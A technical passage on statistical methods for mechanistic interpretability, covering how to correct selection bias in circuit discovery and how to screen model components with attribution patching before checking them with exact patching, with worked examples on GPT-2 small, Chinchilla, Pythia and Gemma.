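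### What each remedy leaves uncorrected

The simplest remedy is to split the prompts in two, choose the units on one half, and measure them only once on the other. A researcher who tries 20 circuits on the held-out half and reports the best is selecting again, and if all 20 are equally good, the reported score will be too high by nearly two standard errors. Both halves also share the same templates, so the split doesn't show whether the circuit works on differently built sentences.

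Testing this requires held-out templates. With 15 templates, a researcher could choose the circuit on ten and test it on the other five. The estimate would be less precise, because the test would have only five independent observations. If the circuit recovers 85% of the performance on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between templates, the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 97%.

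A new template can test the explanation of a circuit as well as its list of heads. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) repeated the search for the indirect-object circuit on prompts that mention the right name two or three times. All 26 heads appeared again, and the circuit needed ten more edges for each extra mention. According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit suppresses the name that occurs twice. That explanation was incomplete, because the rule can't pick out the right answer when both names are repeated.

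Without such a test, researchers should limit the claim to the prompts they used. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of multiple-choice questions in the language model Chinchilla, restricts its account of what the heads do to the exact distribution it tested. It then reports the same results on a second, artificial dataset as a sign that they may generalise.

Bootstrap selection doesn't need new data. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small with a non-negligible score on the indirect-object task had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. To filter out such edges, they drew ten bootstrap resamples, calculated each edge's mean score $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across them, and kept the edge if the interval

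$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

was entirely on one side of a threshold. This interval is too narrow. The standard deviation across resamples already estimates the standard error of the edge's score. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ gives the precision with which ten resamples estimate the average over all possible resamples, and that says nothing about other prompts. With a threshold of zero, about 55% of edges with no mean effect would pass. More resamples would let through even more of them, although the data stayed the same.

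Without the division, the filter would remove most edges whose sign is uncertain, but the scores of the surviving edges would still be inflated because they were chosen by a cutoff on the same prompts. The filter also removes edges whose helpful and harmful effects cancel out on average. Whether the filter helps depends on the goal. On the validation data, it improved the benchmark's performance metric in all six combinations of model and task, but made the circuit match the full network's behaviour less closely in four of them.

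Researchers can also keep the original data and widen the intervals. Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction when a researcher picks the best of several candidates. For 144 heads with a standard error of 0.05, each interval then extends 0.18 logits to either side. The best-looking head with no effect gets an interval from −0.05 to 0.31, which correctly includes zero, but the central estimate is still 0.13. A different correction finds the true effect that would produce the observed one on average, given that the head had to pass the cutoff. For the head in the earlier table, it brings a measured 0.20 back to about 0.10. Both methods require knowing exactly how the researcher made the selection, so there is no formula for someone who looked at a heat map and picked the interesting heads.

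Researchers can address undisclosed choices by fixing their analysis plan in advance. Mahale published a plan before the main experiment, including the thresholds and two draft abstracts for opposite results, and logged every deviation. The planned comparison suggested that discovered circuits yielded less consistent statements than random ones. This was an artefact of circuit size, and the order reversed when the circuits were the same size. The paper reports both results, so readers can see which one came from the plan.

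Plans are weaker evidence in interpretability than in medicine. A drug company can't know a trial's results before treating the patients, but anyone can download GPT-2 small and run the whole experiment before writing the plan. A date on the plan doesn't rule this out. Prompts that someone else writes and keeps private, like the benchmark's private test set, are a stronger safeguard.

None of these remedies corrects a poor choice of metric. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between logits and probabilities can change which components look most important. Suppose head A adds 1 logit to the correct name's lead over the wrong name on prompts where the two are tied, and head B adds 2 logits on prompts where the correct name already leads by 4. B looks twice as important in logits. But A raises the correct name's share of the two names' combined probability from 50% to 73%, while B raises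 it from 98.2% to 99.8%, so A looks about 15 times as important in probability. Repeating the test on more prompts of the same kinds would give the same two rankings.

### Screening with gradients and checking by patching

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, far too many to patch one at a time. They therefore first estimate every effect from gradients (attribution patching), which takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, and then use exact patching to check the units with the largest estimates.

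The second stage replaces the estimates with exact effects, so a unit that ranked highly because of an approximation error drops in the ranking. False positives are therefore a minor problem in the first stage. Missing a unit is worse, because nobody checks the units with small estimates. If both stages use the same prompts, sampling error remains, and the researcher needs fresh prompts to remove it.

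Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why a gradient estimate of patching misses a unit. The first is that attention is *saturated*. A head's attention weight is an S-shaped function of a score, nearly flat at both ends. At a score of 10, the weight is 0.99995 and the slope is 0.000045. Patching that lowers the score to −2 reduces the weight by 0.88, but the gradient estimate of the reduction is only 0.0005. The second is that two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 11% too large, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true effect.

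Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. To prevent cancellation, it also blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. With these changes, the method misses fewer units, but it may still miss some.

Checking a few of the remaining units at random is not enough to rule out many important ones. If a researcher patches 59 random neurons in GPT-2 small and none has an important effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the model's neurons do, but that could still be up to about 1,840 neurons.

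Kramár and colleagues instead patch many random subsets of units at once. For each unit, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference $\bar{d}$ estimates the unit's own effect, and every run provides information about every unit. The null hypothesis is that the unit's effect is at least $\theta$, and the test statistic is

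$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{d}|}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the difference. As in an equivalence test, rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the effect is small. To claim that they missed *no* unit with an effect of $\theta$ or more, they have to reject the null hypothesis for every remaining unit, so they use the largest of the p-values. The smallest $\theta$ that passes is an upper bound on the missed effects.

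This bound needs no correction for multiple tests, because adding units can only make it harder to reject all the null hypotheses. Selecting the largest difference errs on the safe side, because it raises the bound. Suppose 1,000 remaining units have no effect and each difference has a standard error of 0.01. The largest difference will be about 0.034 by chance, and the 95% bound will be about 0.05. More subsets would lower the bound. It covers only what each unit does on its own, so two units that compensate for each other could both fall below it.

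Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to identify unreliable estimates before any patching. They found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch rather than from the patched unit's own nonlinearity. They estimate this response from the curvature of the output and divide it by the gradient estimate to get a reliability score. One head in GPT-2 small (layer 4, head 11) had the seventh-largest effect by exact patching, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested limit of 0.3, and adding the curvature term moved it up to 12th.

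The score produces many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, the limit of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. That may be acceptable for a screen, where a false alarm leads to one extra check. The correction can also make estimates worse. On the indirect-object task in the same model, a single correction step raised the error for the five most important components from 22% to 47%, while splitting the patch into five smaller steps lowered it to 18%.

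Exact checks on some units can also be used to correct the unchecked estimates, but only if the checked units are representative. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested this on neurons in three language models. They patched a small sample of neurons drawn evenly from the whole ranking, calculated the median error of those neurons' estimates, and shifted all the unchecked estimates by that amount. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

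Calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the average error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on Gemma's indirect-object prompts. The measurements were exact, but neurons chosen for their large estimates were a poor guide to the rest. The choice of sample hardly mattered for finding the most important neurons. On Gemma, checking only the largest estimates found nearly all of the top ten, and so did adding the representative sample.
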